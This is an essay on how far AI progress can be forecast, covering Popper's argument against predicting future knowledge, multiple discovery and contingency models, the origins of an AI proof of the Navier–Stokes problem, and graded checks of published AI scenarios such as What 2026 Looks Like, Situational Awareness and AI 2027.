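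McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would soon outrun its food supply and starve. Malthus relied on the farming knowledge of his day and couldn't have known how much food later methods would produce.

Popper found the second step convincing in itself, since people can't know today what they will learn only tomorrow. But he accepted that this was not a logical proof, as Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* points out. He published a fuller argument in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he tried to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

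In a simplified version of the argument, a computer will finish a long calculation on Friday, and on Monday someone asks it to predict the answer. To do so reliably, it has to work out what its own calculation will produce. If it does this on Monday, even by a shortcut, it already has the answer, so the answer is no longer a future result. If it needs until Friday, it hasn't predicted anything.

This argument doesn't depend on chance, so it would apply even to a machine in a fully deterministic world. Popper likewise concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

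The best-known illustration is in Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the speaker describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years, because describing it has already invented it. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of the book, includes a caution from the same chapter that people can often explain, after the fact, discoveries they couldn't have predicted.

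### Does the conclusion follow?

In the first step of his argument, Popper claimed only that knowledge influences history "strongly", so he claimed to rule out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. That extent varies a great deal among AI forecasts. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss needed no new ideas, whereas the 2022 jump in MATH scores depended on new methods.

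The effects of new knowledge can be predictable even when its content isn't, because many different discoveries can lead to the same result. Memory chips kept getting cheaper for decades through inventions that nobody could have described at the start, and Farmer and Lafond's trend forecasts did not depend on knowing what those inventions would be.

Popper would have objected that a trend is not a law, because it can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He therefore denied that a trend could support a scientific prediction. He contrasted human history with eclipses, which astronomers can predict because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. AI research is none of these, and the doubling time of METR's time horizon shortened after developers found new training methods.

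This is a good reason not to treat a trend as certain, but people can still give probabilities, which need only some evidence about how often similar trends break. Mises Wire notes a related reply from some of Marx's defenders, who say that he described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable.

### Ways around the second step

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher accepts that nobody can predict the content of future science, but in *The problem of future knowledge* (2012) he sees no difficulty in predicting that someone will make a particular discovery. Mathematics has the clearest cases. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so anyone in 2025 could predict, without knowing any of the proof, that AI would soon prove it. Predicting the full proof would have been strictly impossible, because a complete description of a proof is itself a proof.

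A forecaster can also predict a level of performance without specifying the method, as forecasts of benchmark scores do. MacIntyre's speaker could have predicted that people would one day move heavy loads overland with a tenth of the effort. That prediction would have been useful for planning construction, even though it doesn't describe the wheel.

People can sometimes give a rough description of a device long before it works. In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio signals through satellites that stay above the same point on Earth, and engineers put the first satellite into that kind of orbit in 1964. Clarke was right about the function and the orbit, but he expected the satellites to carry crews.

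*The structure of invention* (2007), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, describes an inventor as starting with a principle and then looking for working parts to put it into practice. Each part can raise problems, whose solutions raise more problems, until every one is something the inventor can physically deal with. The principle may therefore be public for years before anyone has the parts.

Even the wheel fits this description better than MacIntyre's story suggests. In *Why Did It Take So Long To Invent the Wheel?*, Pickens summarises a report that the difficult part was connecting a stable, stationary platform to a rolling cylinder. Someone who predicted "a cart that moves on something round" would have known the principle but not how to make it work. MacIntyre's speaker goes into much more detail by describing the hub and axle, but would still have had to make them fit.

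Rescher's own evidence is mixed. To show how poor forecasts of science have been, he quotes the physicist Robert Millikan, who thought it "highly improbable" that there was much subatomic energy to tap. But Millikan was commenting on Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had speculated about atomic bombs. Soddy was right that such bombs might be possible, though he couldn't have said how they would work because nuclear fission was still unknown.

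Popper's argument about predictors also leaves open the possibility that someone else could predict a discovery. *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse 2025) discusses a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which people from two groups move house whenever too many of their neighbours belong to the other group. No simple formula gives the resulting pattern of neighbourhoods, but a computer can simulate the moves faster than people could make them. In the same way, a faster or better-informed researcher might predict what a slower one will find.

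A faster researcher can describe a discovery before others make it only by making it first. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where astronomers should look for an unknown planet, now called Neptune. They predicted in considerable detail what observers would discover. But the calculation was itself a discovery, which nobody could have described in the same detail beforehand. Popper's limit therefore still applies to a better-informed predictor, but one step earlier.

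### What the argument rules out

By Popper's argument, a forecaster cannot give a well-founded, complete description of an idea that neither they nor anyone they can learn from has had, or make precise forecasts that depend on its content. For example, nobody can fit a scaling law to a training method that doesn't exist yet.

Popper's argument doesn't rule out forecasts of whether someone will solve a problem, by what date, and how well the solution will perform. It doesn't rule out lucky guesses either, because Popper was writing about rational and scientific methods. A forecaster can also spread probability over several known methods, say 30% on one and 20% on another, as long as some is left for methods that nobody has thought of, but can't divide that remaining share among specific methods.

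Rescher describes a more gradual limit, in which we become less certain of an estimate as we make it more precise. Someone may be quite sure that a tree is 25 feet tall, give or take 5, and virtually certain if the margin is 10. The same trade-off applies to every forecast, including forecasts about things people understand well, so Popper's limit isn't necessarily the reason a forecast gets a detail wrong.

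A discovery is even harder to describe in advance when the forecaster lacks the necessary concepts. Rescher points out that the ancients didn't know their swords contained carbon and couldn't have understood this if told. Similarly, Newton couldn't have understood quantum physics. When a discovery combines familiar parts, this problem disappears, and people may be able to name the right method without knowing that it will work.

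Rescher goes further and argues that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is. That seems too strong, since atomic energy was very important and Soddy had anticipated it.

### Discoveries that several people make

If several people make the same discovery independently, its arrival probably didn't depend on any one of them. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. Robert Merton later examined 264 and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. The telephone is one example. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, writes that besides Alexander Graham Bell and his rival Elisha Gray, at least three people had built working models years earlier. Kelly concludes that telephone lines would have crossed the country whether Bell or Gray had won the patent.

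The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that Merton's figures look much like the result of chance. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. Some apples end up with several hands on them and others with none.

| People who make the same discovery | Merton's cases | Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
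| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The fit is close except in the last row. But Price could choose the number of apples to suit the data, so the fit shows only that his explanation is possible. In his model, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples. A discovery can therefore be within reach and still not be made in a given period.

The chance that somebody makes it depends on m, the average number of independent successes to expect in that period:

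P(at least one success) = 1 − e^(−m)

The chance of at least one success is 63% when the expected number of successes, m, is 1, and 95% when m is 3. If three equally capable teams together account for m = 3, a forecaster can be 95% sure that somebody will succeed but have no better than a one-in-three chance of naming the first.

The form of a discovery is less predictable than its arrival. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, but with different notation and basic concepts. Historians count this as one discovery made twice because they ignore those differences. Lists of such repeated discoveries also leave out discoveries that were within reach but that nobody made at the time, so they can't show that most discoveries are inevitable. For example, archaeologists quoted in Pickens's summary think people probably invented the wheel only once, in one place.

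### The case of reasoning models

Outsiders had good reasons to expect something like o1 before OpenAI released it in September 2024. It relies on the principle that a model can do better if it computes for longer before it answers. In 2021 Andy Jones found that programs playing the board game Hex could make up for less training by computing more at each move. The same year, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined future models that write notes to themselves. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google got large models to solve many more arithmetic problems by including worked steps in the prompt.

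Even Minerva's 50.3% on MATH depended on extra computation. Google had the model answer each problem many times and graded only its most common answer. With a single attempt per problem, the model scored 33.6%.

Noam Brown, who had developed poker programs that search ahead before they act, joined OpenAI in 2023. He wrote publicly that a general version of such methods could be hugely valuable even if it made models 1,000 times slower. He thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, might justify the slowdown.

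Outsiders didn't know how to train a model to make good use of the extra time. Two months after o1 appeared, the computer scientist Sasha Rush still listed four possible training methods in a talk on how it might work. A developer could reward the model for correct final answers, grade each step of its reasoning, have it search through a tree of possible steps, or teach it to correct its own mistakes. OpenAI had said it used reinforcement learning but had not published the details.

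In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a successful training method that relied mainly on rewarding correct final answers to problems a computer could check. This training alone raised one model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek had also tried tree search and grading individual steps, without much success.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a similar recipe within days. This resembles the cases on Merton's list, but the two companies weren't fully independent, because both knew from o1 that some method of this kind worked. Knowing this is useful when deciding what to try.

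The recipe contained no new concept. In February 2024 DeepSeek had described the same learning algorithm and used it to raise a small model's MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%. A careful reader could have written down something close to the recipe almost a year early, but would have had little reason to expect an enormous gain on a larger model rather than another five points. Only an experiment could show which would happen, much as Popper's computer could get its answer only by doing the calculation.

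The release date was hard to forecast partly because the work was secret, rather than because the discovery had yet to be made. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which some employees thought might be a breakthrough. From then on, people inside the company could have forecast the timing much better than outsiders. Outsiders could reasonably expect a release within a year or two, but had little basis for naming September 2024 or for predicting that DeepSeek would be the company to publish a detailed recipe.

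By early 2024, public information justified giving some probability to faster progress, but forecasters couldn't determine from it how much faster. Reasoning models went on to improve more than twice as fast as other models on Epoch AI's index, but nobody could measure that difference until there were reasoning models to test.

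## How small causes decide which details come about

Secrecy made o1's release date hard for outsiders to forecast, but even people who know every secret can fail to predict a detail if it depends on events too small to notice in advance. Philosophers of history and biology call such details contingent.

### What contingency means

In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem describes an outcome as more contingent the more it depends on small differences in the initial conditions. A contingent detail is therefore one that small changes in earlier events would have altered.

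Chance alone doesn't make an outcome contingent. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty gives the example of a marble dropped into a bowl. Chance may decide where the marble lands, but it rolls to the bottom from any starting point.

History can be contingent without involving chance. Bouterse (2016) points out in *Nature and history* that even in a deterministic world, where each state allows only one successor, two histories that start almost alike can end up far apart. The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 may have been fully determined, but in a slightly different situation he could have survived, and there might have been no world war.

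Nobody can look up a detail that depends on events still to come. This is different from not knowing something that is already settled, which somebody else may know, as insiders presumably knew Grok 4's release date.

Beatty's account starts from a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould claimed that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and that different starting points lead to different outcomes even in the same environment. If both claims are true, the earlier events were necessary for what happened but didn't guarantee it. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, Beatty objects that sensitivity to small differences doesn't explain where those differences come from, and argues that Gould meant real chance. Forecasters can leave open whether the differences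 are random, since a difference too small to measure affects their forecasts just as a random one would.

Biologists have come close to running Gould's experiment. Richard Lenski and his colleagues started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* under the same conditions, with citrate that the bacteria couldn't feed on. After 30,000 generations no population had evolved the ability to use it, but by 31,500 generations one had. When they thawed frozen ancestors of that population and let them evolve again, the ability appeared repeatedly. Nobody could have said at the start which population would succeed, but later this one would have been a good guess, because its lineage had already changed in ways that made the last steps likely.

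Other outcomes recur despite different histories. Beatty describes how Jonathan Losos and colleagues studied *Anolis* lizards on four Caribbean islands. No species lives on more than one island, yet every island has a short-legged lizard that lives on twigs and a longer-legged one that lives on tree trunks and the ground. It is much safer to forecast that an island will have a twig lizard than to forecast its species, so the same event can be predictable under one description and contingent under another.

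### The Pólya urn

A model by the mathematician George Pólya shows how small early events can determine a large outcome. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each red draw makes later red draws more likely.

The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere. Any particular sequence of n draws that includes k reds has a probability of k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers up to k. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, and multiplying the two gives:

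P(k reds in n draws) = 1/(n + 1)

In 100 draws, getting 100 reds is just as likely as getting exactly 50. In the long run, every share of reds from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

Without the extra ball, each draw would still be random, but the proportion of red draws would approach 50% every time. The extra ball reinforces early luck instead of letting it average out, so early chance events shape the final result. This is called path dependence. If the first draw is red, for example, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority.

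Later draws matter less. If the urn is evenly split when someone makes a forecast, the typical error in predicting the final share is:

| Draws so far | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 points |
| 10 | 14 points |
| 100 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points |

The total number of balls, by contrast, is never in doubt. After n draws it is always n + 2.

Nobody can tell from a single finished urn that luck decided the result. The draws have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose weighting was picked at random before the first toss. If red came out ahead with the coin, the weighting favoured it all along, whereas neither colour started with an advantage in the urn. Only a second run would show the difference, because the same coin would settle at the same share of red and a new urn would probably settle at a different one. The history of AI has run only once, so a company's success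 doesn't show by itself that its approach was better.

### Competing technologies and the keyboard

The economist W. Brian Arthur built a similar process into a 1989 model of two competing technologies. Half the buyers prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Suppose a buyer's preference counts as much as 10 existing users. Once A leads by more than 10 users, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and B never gains another customer. On average, one technology gets that far ahead after 121 buyers. Before the first buyer arrives, it is already certain that one technology will take over the market, but each has an equal chance of being the one that does.

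The economist Paul David described a real case in 1985. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because employers owned QWERTY machines, and employers bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. David argued that this kept QWERTY in place even though the Dvorak layout, from the 1930s, was faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak was poor. The US Navy trial that its supporters cited had weak controls and probably involved August Dvorak himself, and a government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists.

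The dispute then moved to the definition of path dependence. According to Bouterse, Liebowitz and Margolis linked path dependence to market failure in 1995 and concluded on that basis that it can't occur in economics. David rejected the link and defined a path-dependent process as one that isn't guaranteed to reach a "unique, globally stable equilibrium configuration", whether or not the outcome is efficient.

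David's definition is more useful for forecasting. If the two layouts are about equally good, typists have lost nothing, but comparing the layouts wouldn't have helped anyone predict the winner. Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism still suggests that early luck should matter less when one option is clearly better, because people then have a strong reason to switch to it.

### The Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how much quality limits luck by running the same market several times. From October 2004 to March 2005, 14,341 people, most of them under 25, visited a website where they could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier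 visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

The researchers measured each song's quality by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts. To measure its unpredictability, they averaged the differences in its share of downloads between all 28 pairs of worlds. If there were only three worlds and a song's shares were 2%, 5% and 11%, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, and the average would be 6.

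The worlds would have differed somewhat even without social influence, because each had only about 700 visitors, who downloaded little more than one song each on average. To estimate how much, the researchers split the independent group at random into halves of about 700, repeated this a thousand times, and measured the gaps between the halves. The gaps between the worlds were significantly larger than those between the halves. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see the download counts.

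They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then with the songs listed by popularity, which increased both inequality and unpredictability. The ranked list may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers recruited differently the second time and the share of female visitors rose from 36% to 74%, but they doubt that this made much difference.

Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank, and the best songs varied most in market share.

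A follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, made the least popular songs look the most popular, and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though this didn't hold for the market as a whole.

These results are much more relevant to which AI products people adopt or which research methods become fashionable than to benchmark scores, which a program calculates regardless of which model is popular. Social influence on those choices may be even stronger than in the experiment, which had no advertising, reviews or discussion between participants.

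### How far rich data helps

Martin and colleagues tested whether better data could overcome these limits, using 852 million tweets containing links from February 2015. They predicted how many times people would share each tweet from its subject, facts about its author, and the past success of both the author and the link. They scored the predictions by R², the proportion of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average.

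The best model reached 0.42 on all the tweets and 0.48 on the 183 million with the fullest data. A model that used only the author's past success did almost as well. Models that used only the content and the past success of the link scored below 0.05.

Missing information could explain part of this gap, so the researchers also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million users, where they could know everything except who would happen to pass a post on to whom. When every post was equally appealing, the highest possible R² was 0.93. When appeal varied by 15% between posts, and the forecaster still knew it exactly, the limit fell to 0.60. This is probably because more appealing posts can spread much further, so chance can make a bigger difference to how far they spread. The model of sharing is very simple, and the exact limits could differ on a real network.

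Martin and colleagues excluded what they call "peeking", in which a forecaster watches the first shares before predicting the final total. Peeking works well, as does forecasting the urn after 100 draws. Film studios, for example, can predict total ticket sales from the opening weekend, but by then it is too late to make a different film. Many forecasts about which AI company will lead also rely on peeking. They may be accurate because the company they name is already ahead, but that doesn't show that anyone could have picked it at the start.

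### The hardware lottery

Research methods can benefit from early luck too. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications these networks require. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, turned out to be much better at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

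In the early 1980s, researchers wrote that neural networks would need highly parallel hardware. But the specialised machines of that period mostly suited other kinds of AI, and the few promising neural network chips were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market. A forecaster could have known that neural networks needed parallel hardware and still not have guessed that gamers would pay for it.

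A method's success then makes further success more likely. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. The investment pays off only if people use the chip for more than three years, so chip makers design for methods that are already popular. This makes those methods cheaper to use and puts unusual ones at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that something similar could happen to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in steps, because chip makers are optimising for transformers, the design behind most current language models.

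*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that researchers can also shape future hardware by developing methods for it early, which creates a market for it. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different machines. Deep networks eventually succeeded, so their history is evidence that hardware can delay a method by decades, but not that it can prevent one from ever succeeding. But that history would not include ideas that never got suitable hardware.

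### How the Navier–Stokes attempt began

Much smaller events affected the first AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. On August 28, OpenAI began training a new model, which soon did unusually well on mathematics benchmarks.
2. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They decided to try the new model on all the open ones.
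3. They also gave it some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.
4. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
5. On September 5, one group found the proof.

The rumour about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster was wrong. They had solved a different version of the Euler problem, not a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its proof, when it contacted them to offer a joint announcement. Scientific American reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster's work had gone slowly until a breakthrough on August 15. If the breakthrough had come a few weeks later, or if the rumour had been accurate, OpenAI might not have started on September 1.

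OpenAI has an interest in how people tell this story. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about the outside mathematicians' unpublished research, and The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how the work began. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they published it. It first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. By September 10 it had checked and found that Buckmaster's prompts had no influence, according to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's claim that a rumour prompted the attempt is more credible than most claims companies make about themselves, because it makes the work look less independent.

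The small events explain the date and the choice of problem better than the solution. OpenAI already had a model that was much better at mathematics, and somebody would probably have tried it on famous problems soon. The same companies nearly clashed again in October, when OpenAI announced a proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium Prize problem. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that a mathematician was openly working on the same result with an Anthropic employee.

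Even when one team is slightly ahead, the date can be easier to predict than the winner. Suppose one team is likely to finish a month before another, but each team's date is uncertain by about three months. The leading team will finish first only 59% of the time, but the date of the first solution is uncertain by only two and a half months.

Experts had misjudged the mathematical answer, even though no sequence of events could have changed it. Diego Córdoba, whose work the proof built on, told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes". Someone with enough mathematical insight could have avoided that error in 2016, but could not have used mathematics to predict that a false rumour would start the successful attempt.

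### Which details are easier to foresee

The number of people who share a decision also affects how predictable it is. *Contingency and History*, which compares robust and fragile episodes of human history, identifies command-and-control institutions as an important source of contingency. Processes that involve a whole population, within fairly stable institutions, are more robust. The rise in the best benchmark score resembles such a process, because many teams compete for it and if one fails, another may succeed.

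A company's leadership can change within days. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. He returned five days later, after more than 700 employees demanded it, and most of the board was replaced. Forecasting OpenAI's strategy that week meant forecasting the choices of a handful of people. Whether a law passes can also depend on one official or a few votes.

Products depend on early users as well as on the company. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022. After that, it was easy to predict that rivals would offer chatbots too, but that forecast relied on having already seen ChatGPT succeed.

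The table gives rough judgments of foreseeability rather than measured success rates.

| Type of detail | What fixes it | How foreseeable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate level, such as the best score by any model | The combined efforts of many teams, their spending and the methods they share | Fairly good a year ahead if the forecast gives a range, much worse after several years |
| Method | Earlier research, available hardware and the results of new experiments | Forecasters can give probabilities to known methods but can't describe unknown ones |
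| Leader | Existing advantages, secret work and a few people's decisions | Good while one company is far ahead, close to a coin toss in a tight race |
| Order of achievements | How hard each task is for AI, and which ones people try first | Good when one task is a step towards another, poor for separate problems of similar difficulty |
| Product form | Design choices, early users and imitation | Poor before a launch, better once one product is popular |
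| Political response | Accidents, elections, lobbying and individual officials | Growing pressure to act may be visible early, but the content and date of a law usually aren't |

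## Detailed scenarios checked against events

Even a forecaster who is usually right about individual details will almost never get a whole scenario right. If a scenario contains 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.

### The conjunction rule

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

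People often break this rule because added detail makes a story easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in 1983. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it would suspend relations with the United States. The second group gave higher estimates, although relations could also have broken down without an invasion.

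Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of two of the best-known AI scenarios, acknowledged in an interview that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*).

The 20 claims are more likely to all come true if they are linked. Suppose they all depend on whether AI improves quickly, which has an 80% chance of happening. Each claim is 95% likely if it does and 20% likely if it doesn't, so each still has an 80% chance overall.

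| Relation between the claims | Chance that all 20 are true | Number likely to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.2% | about 16 |
| Linked through one assumption | 29% | about 19 if it holds, about 4 if it doesn't |
| All true or all false together | 80% | 20 or 0 |

This only helps if 80% is each claim's overall chance of coming true. If it is the chance given that all the earlier claims have come true, it already accounts for the links between them, and the chance that all 20 come true is again 1.2%.

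Almost every scenario is false as a whole, so it makes more sense to grade its claims one by one. But links between the claims also make a high score less impressive. By the formula for correlated errors, the 20 linked claims in the example carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so an author who gets 19 of them right may have made only one good judgment.

### What 2026 Looks Like

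Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and continued in the same way to 2026. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story. Much of what he wrote about the technology held up:

- Developers would turn text predictors into chatbots, then have models write notes to themselves and combine them into "bureaucracies", which people now call multi-agent systems.
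- By 2023 the largest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue would cover the cost within about a year.
- The largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.
- In 2025 developers would care more about running models for longer than about making them bigger.
- In 2026 AI assistants would finally work for serious economic tasks.

His political and cultural claims did much worse:

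- By 2024 AI-generated propaganda would drive much of the political content that Americans read online.
- Companies would train chatbots to nudge users towards approved opinions.
- By 2026 the internet would have split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons would have built a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and payment systems.
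- Kamala Harris would win the 2024 presidential election, which the story mentions only in passing.

There are exceptions on both sides. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States and China would clash over chips, with export controls, but he expected this in 2024 and it began in 2022. He wrongly expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. He also predicted that in 2025 AI would match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and that this work would produce the first good AI agents. Cicero, an AI, reached roughly that level in 2022, and the agents came instead from training on mathematics, programming and web research.

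Summaries of the essay vary a great deal. The writer Scott Alexander, who later worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027, declares in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right", and then lists exceptions. Jonny Spicer graded 35 claims in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Year in the story | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
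| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

That is 54% fully right overall, with the share falling from 78% for the first year to 44% for the third. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several scores after Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, saw a draft.

Another careful reader could easily reach a different total. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train anything "substantially bigger" in 2024. Spicer counts this among the most impressive predictions, while Collier lists it among those that didn't come true, because companies did train some bigger models. Both readings are reasonable because Kokotajlo never said how much bigger a model had to be to count.

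### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, that companies would build trillion-dollar computing clusters, and that the US government would take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028.

The published evaluations largely agree about the inputs to AI. Aschenbrenner expected training compute to grow about threefold a year, and better methods to contribute about as much. The overall pace was roughly what he predicted, though individual models were up to a factor of three above or below it. Investment grew faster than he expected.

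The evaluations disagree about Aschenbrenner's worst mistake. In March 2026 one reviewer chose his revenue forecast. He had sketched AI revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate at the time of the review was $60 billion. Another reader thought this judgment too harsh, because the forecast was within a factor of two and mid-2026 was still months away.

A mid-2026 evaluation instead examined Aschenbrenner's claim that open-source models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret methods. By then the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones. The very best models were still proprietary, so the claim could be defended on a narrow reading. But Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their secrets so that rival countries couldn't catch up, and secrecy gains a few months at most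 if anyone can then download a nearly equal model. It is therefore fairer to read the claim as predicting a lasting lead over open models, and on that reading it failed.

Readers also disagree about whether he was right to predict an arms race with China. Chinese companies have become much more competitive, which supports his prediction. But China still spends far less on AI than America does, and its government has at times discouraged companies from importing advanced American chips, which a country racing to build powerful AI would be unlikely to do.

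The deadlines for his two boldest near-term claims, about AI researchers and a government project, haven't passed yet. Any assessment of his forecasts so far rests mostly on the claims that were easiest to measure.

### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. They wrote two endings, one in which companies slow down and one in which they race, and called the story "one of many possible futures". When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

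Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 by asking how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. In its simplest form, their multiplier is:

multiplier = time the scenario took to reach a level / time that reality took

For example, the scenario has the leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so on this measure alone events moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

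Other measures gave very different results:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Chinese AI laboratories, mid-2026 | centralised | still competing |

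The best SWE-bench score had been about 72% at the start, so the authors expected a gain of 13 points within a few months. The actual gain was 2.5 points, about a fifth as much. The AI Digest's respondents also overestimated the score on this benchmark, but their forecasts were for the end of the year.

The close race between companies matters more for the story. Much of the plot depends on one company, called OpenBrain, being months ahead and able to use its lead for secret research. If the lead is two months or less, several companies face the same decisions at nearly the same time. A reader of the grading objected that it no longer made sense to speak of a single leader, because different companies were ahead at different things.

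#### From 65% to 75%

The first overall result, in February 2026, was about 65%, but it depended on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Weighting all 15 equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power didn't dominate, and got 58% to 66%.

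The projected dates vary considerably with the choice of average. In the scenario, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027. At 84% it would begin in about May 2027, and at 58% in about April 2028.

An error in one graph makes the forecast's accuracy harder to judge. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published trajectory, which contained the error. The forecast was therefore either almost perfect or far too fast, depending on which trajectory is used. The published one is the right choice for judging what readers were told in 2025.

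Some grades changed because the authors had revised their view of the past. They scored progress on AI's contribution to software research at only 17%. According to a reply on the AI blog Second Thoughts, this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

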